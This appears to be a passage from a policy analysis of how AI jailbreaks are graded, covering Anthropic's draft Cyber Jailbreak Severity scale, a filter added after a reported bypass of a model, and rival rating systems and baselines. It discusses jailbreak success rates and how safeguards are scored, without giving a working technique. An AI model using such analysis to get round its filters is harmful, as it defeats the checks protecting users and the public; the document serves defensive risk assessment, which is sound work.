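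Before the model returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique. At a 1% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic says any answers that get past the filter aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker.

The new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If a developer adds a filter after every incident and never removes one, the system will gradually become less useful. At each revision, developers should therefore retest the system against the limits on both needless refusals and attacks, and they should set a review date for each emergency filter.

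### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing. An assessor using the scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools can do the same |
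| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turn the technique into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

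The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five severity levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is.

Adding scores is a reasonable way to combine these factors if each point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same amount, say roughly three, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the $1 million calculation. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only in spirit, and nobody has shown that a point represents the same increase in danger on every axis.

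Jailbreaks with equal totals can also need different responses. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help with a few tasks might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A public trick that gives slight help might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. The developer should fix the first before it leaks, but the second can probably wait for a scheduled update. A response rule should use the individual scores as well as the level.

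#### Scores that can rise but not fall

An assessor may raise the level calculated from the rubric if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a single output that is severe by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much more dangerous when combined with others.

This rule prevents a developer from calculating "high" and then arguing the result down to "medium", but the developer can still give low scores on the axes in the first place. An independent assessor would be a better protection, especially because the draft would have favoured Anthropic in its own dispute. According to Anthropic's tests, the Amazon bypass offered little or no capability gain, which would put it at or near CJS-0.

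The minimum also applies only to one assessment, so a later assessment of the same behaviour can produce a lower level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two of the example's three versions, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and it finds the flaw when no other tool can. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

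#### What the levels trigger

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, but it has specified an action only for the most severe class. Once it confirms that a jailbreak is in that class, it will immediately start deploying preliminary mitigations. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A trigger that required such damage would come too late to prevent it. Anthropic's commitment also sets no level at which it would withdraw a model and no deadlines for the lower levels. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could have argued about a score instead of adjectives, but they would still have had no agreed score for taking Fable 5 offline.

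### The Frontier Model Forum's rating system

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a proposed industry-wide system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. They don't include discoverability, though an assessor might count it towards ease of deployment.

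When someone publishes a previously secret jailbreak, its discoverability score under CJS rises at once and may push it to a higher level. Under a system that rated only what the technique does and how easily it works, the grade would stay the same, so the developer would need a separate trigger for when a jailbreak becomes public.

CNAS proposes four criteria of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting help is, with a low rating for help that is already available elsewhere, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. "Depth", which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, covers whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer would be of little use for a long attack.

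Ferreira compares the forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating software flaws. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, puts characteristics that may change over time in a "Threat" group, separate from the flaw itself (*Common Vulnerability Scoring System*). This group lowers a flaw's score if it is confirmed that nobody has exploited the flaw or published instructions for doing so.

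Anthropic's draft combines factors that change over time with more stable ones in a single total. A drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 could mean that the developer had made the jailbreak harder to use, or that competitors had released equally dangerous tools. Someone who saw only the level couldn't tell which. A rating system for jailbreaks could follow CVSS and report what a jailbreak enables separately from how that compares with other tools on a given date.

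### When other tools change the baseline

The case for measuring a jailbreak's severity against other tools is that the comparison estimates how much harm a fix would prevent. If every scanner already finds a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a chatbot to find it. Fixing that jailbreak takes engineers' time away from jailbreaks that give attackers new capabilities. The uplift model likewise subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant. The comparison changes the estimate of the harm the assistant adds without changing how much harm is tolerable.

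Fixed baselines can also do harm. If Fable 5 had to refuse everything that was dangerous by 2021 standards, defenders couldn't use it to find flaws that attackers' tools already find. Anthropic therefore designs its filters to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but to treat searches for easier ones as low-risk.

The case against is that added harm can be small for every system while total harm grows. In the $1 million example, let c be the share of harm that attackers could cause anyway with other tools. If the body limits only added harm, the highest acceptable share of successful attackers is

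1% ÷ (1 − c)

This gives the same 2% limit as before when c is 50%, but the limit rises to 10% when c is 90% and to 100% when c is 99%. With a limit of 100%, the chatbot needs no safeguards against this harm, although the harm may be more common than ever.

The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two equally capable chatbots have jailbreaks that give the same dangerous help, and no other tool offers it. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero compared with the other chatbot, so neither developer has a reason to act, even though fixing both would remove the danger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools and are capable enough to give the same help, the weakest safeguards in the industry will help set the standard for everyone else.

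The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies might harmonise their practices. Harmonisation would make scores comparable, but if every company adopted the same moving baseline, it wouldn't stop the "risk creep" that the forum warns about.

Anthropic's comparison with current tools is a sound risk-based way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But the critics are right that it can't show the remaining harm is acceptable, because it sets no limit on the total. If the comparison were used as a condition for keeping a model on the market, the acceptable level of harm would drift with the industry's behaviour.

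A jailbreak's capability gain can fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. For example, a new chatbot that helps people make weapons reduces the capability gain from jailbreaking its rivals. With Log4Shell, the drift looks harmless because the scanners that reduced the gain also help defenders find and repair the flaw. An assessor should therefore record why a score fell. The body can relax its response if defences improved. If another dangerous tool appeared, the body should keep the threshold unchanged and raise the matter with whoever can act on that tool.

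The body can do this by scoring each jailbreak twice, against the tools available today and against those available when it approved the system. The first score determines the order in which jailbreaks are fixed, and the second determines whether the system still meets its threshold. For the first score, the body should count a rival model only for what it does in normal use, so that two developers can't excuse their jailbreaks by pointing to each other's. It should update the baseline date for the second score only when it reviews the total harm from all such systems and publicly decides that it is still willing to accept that harm.
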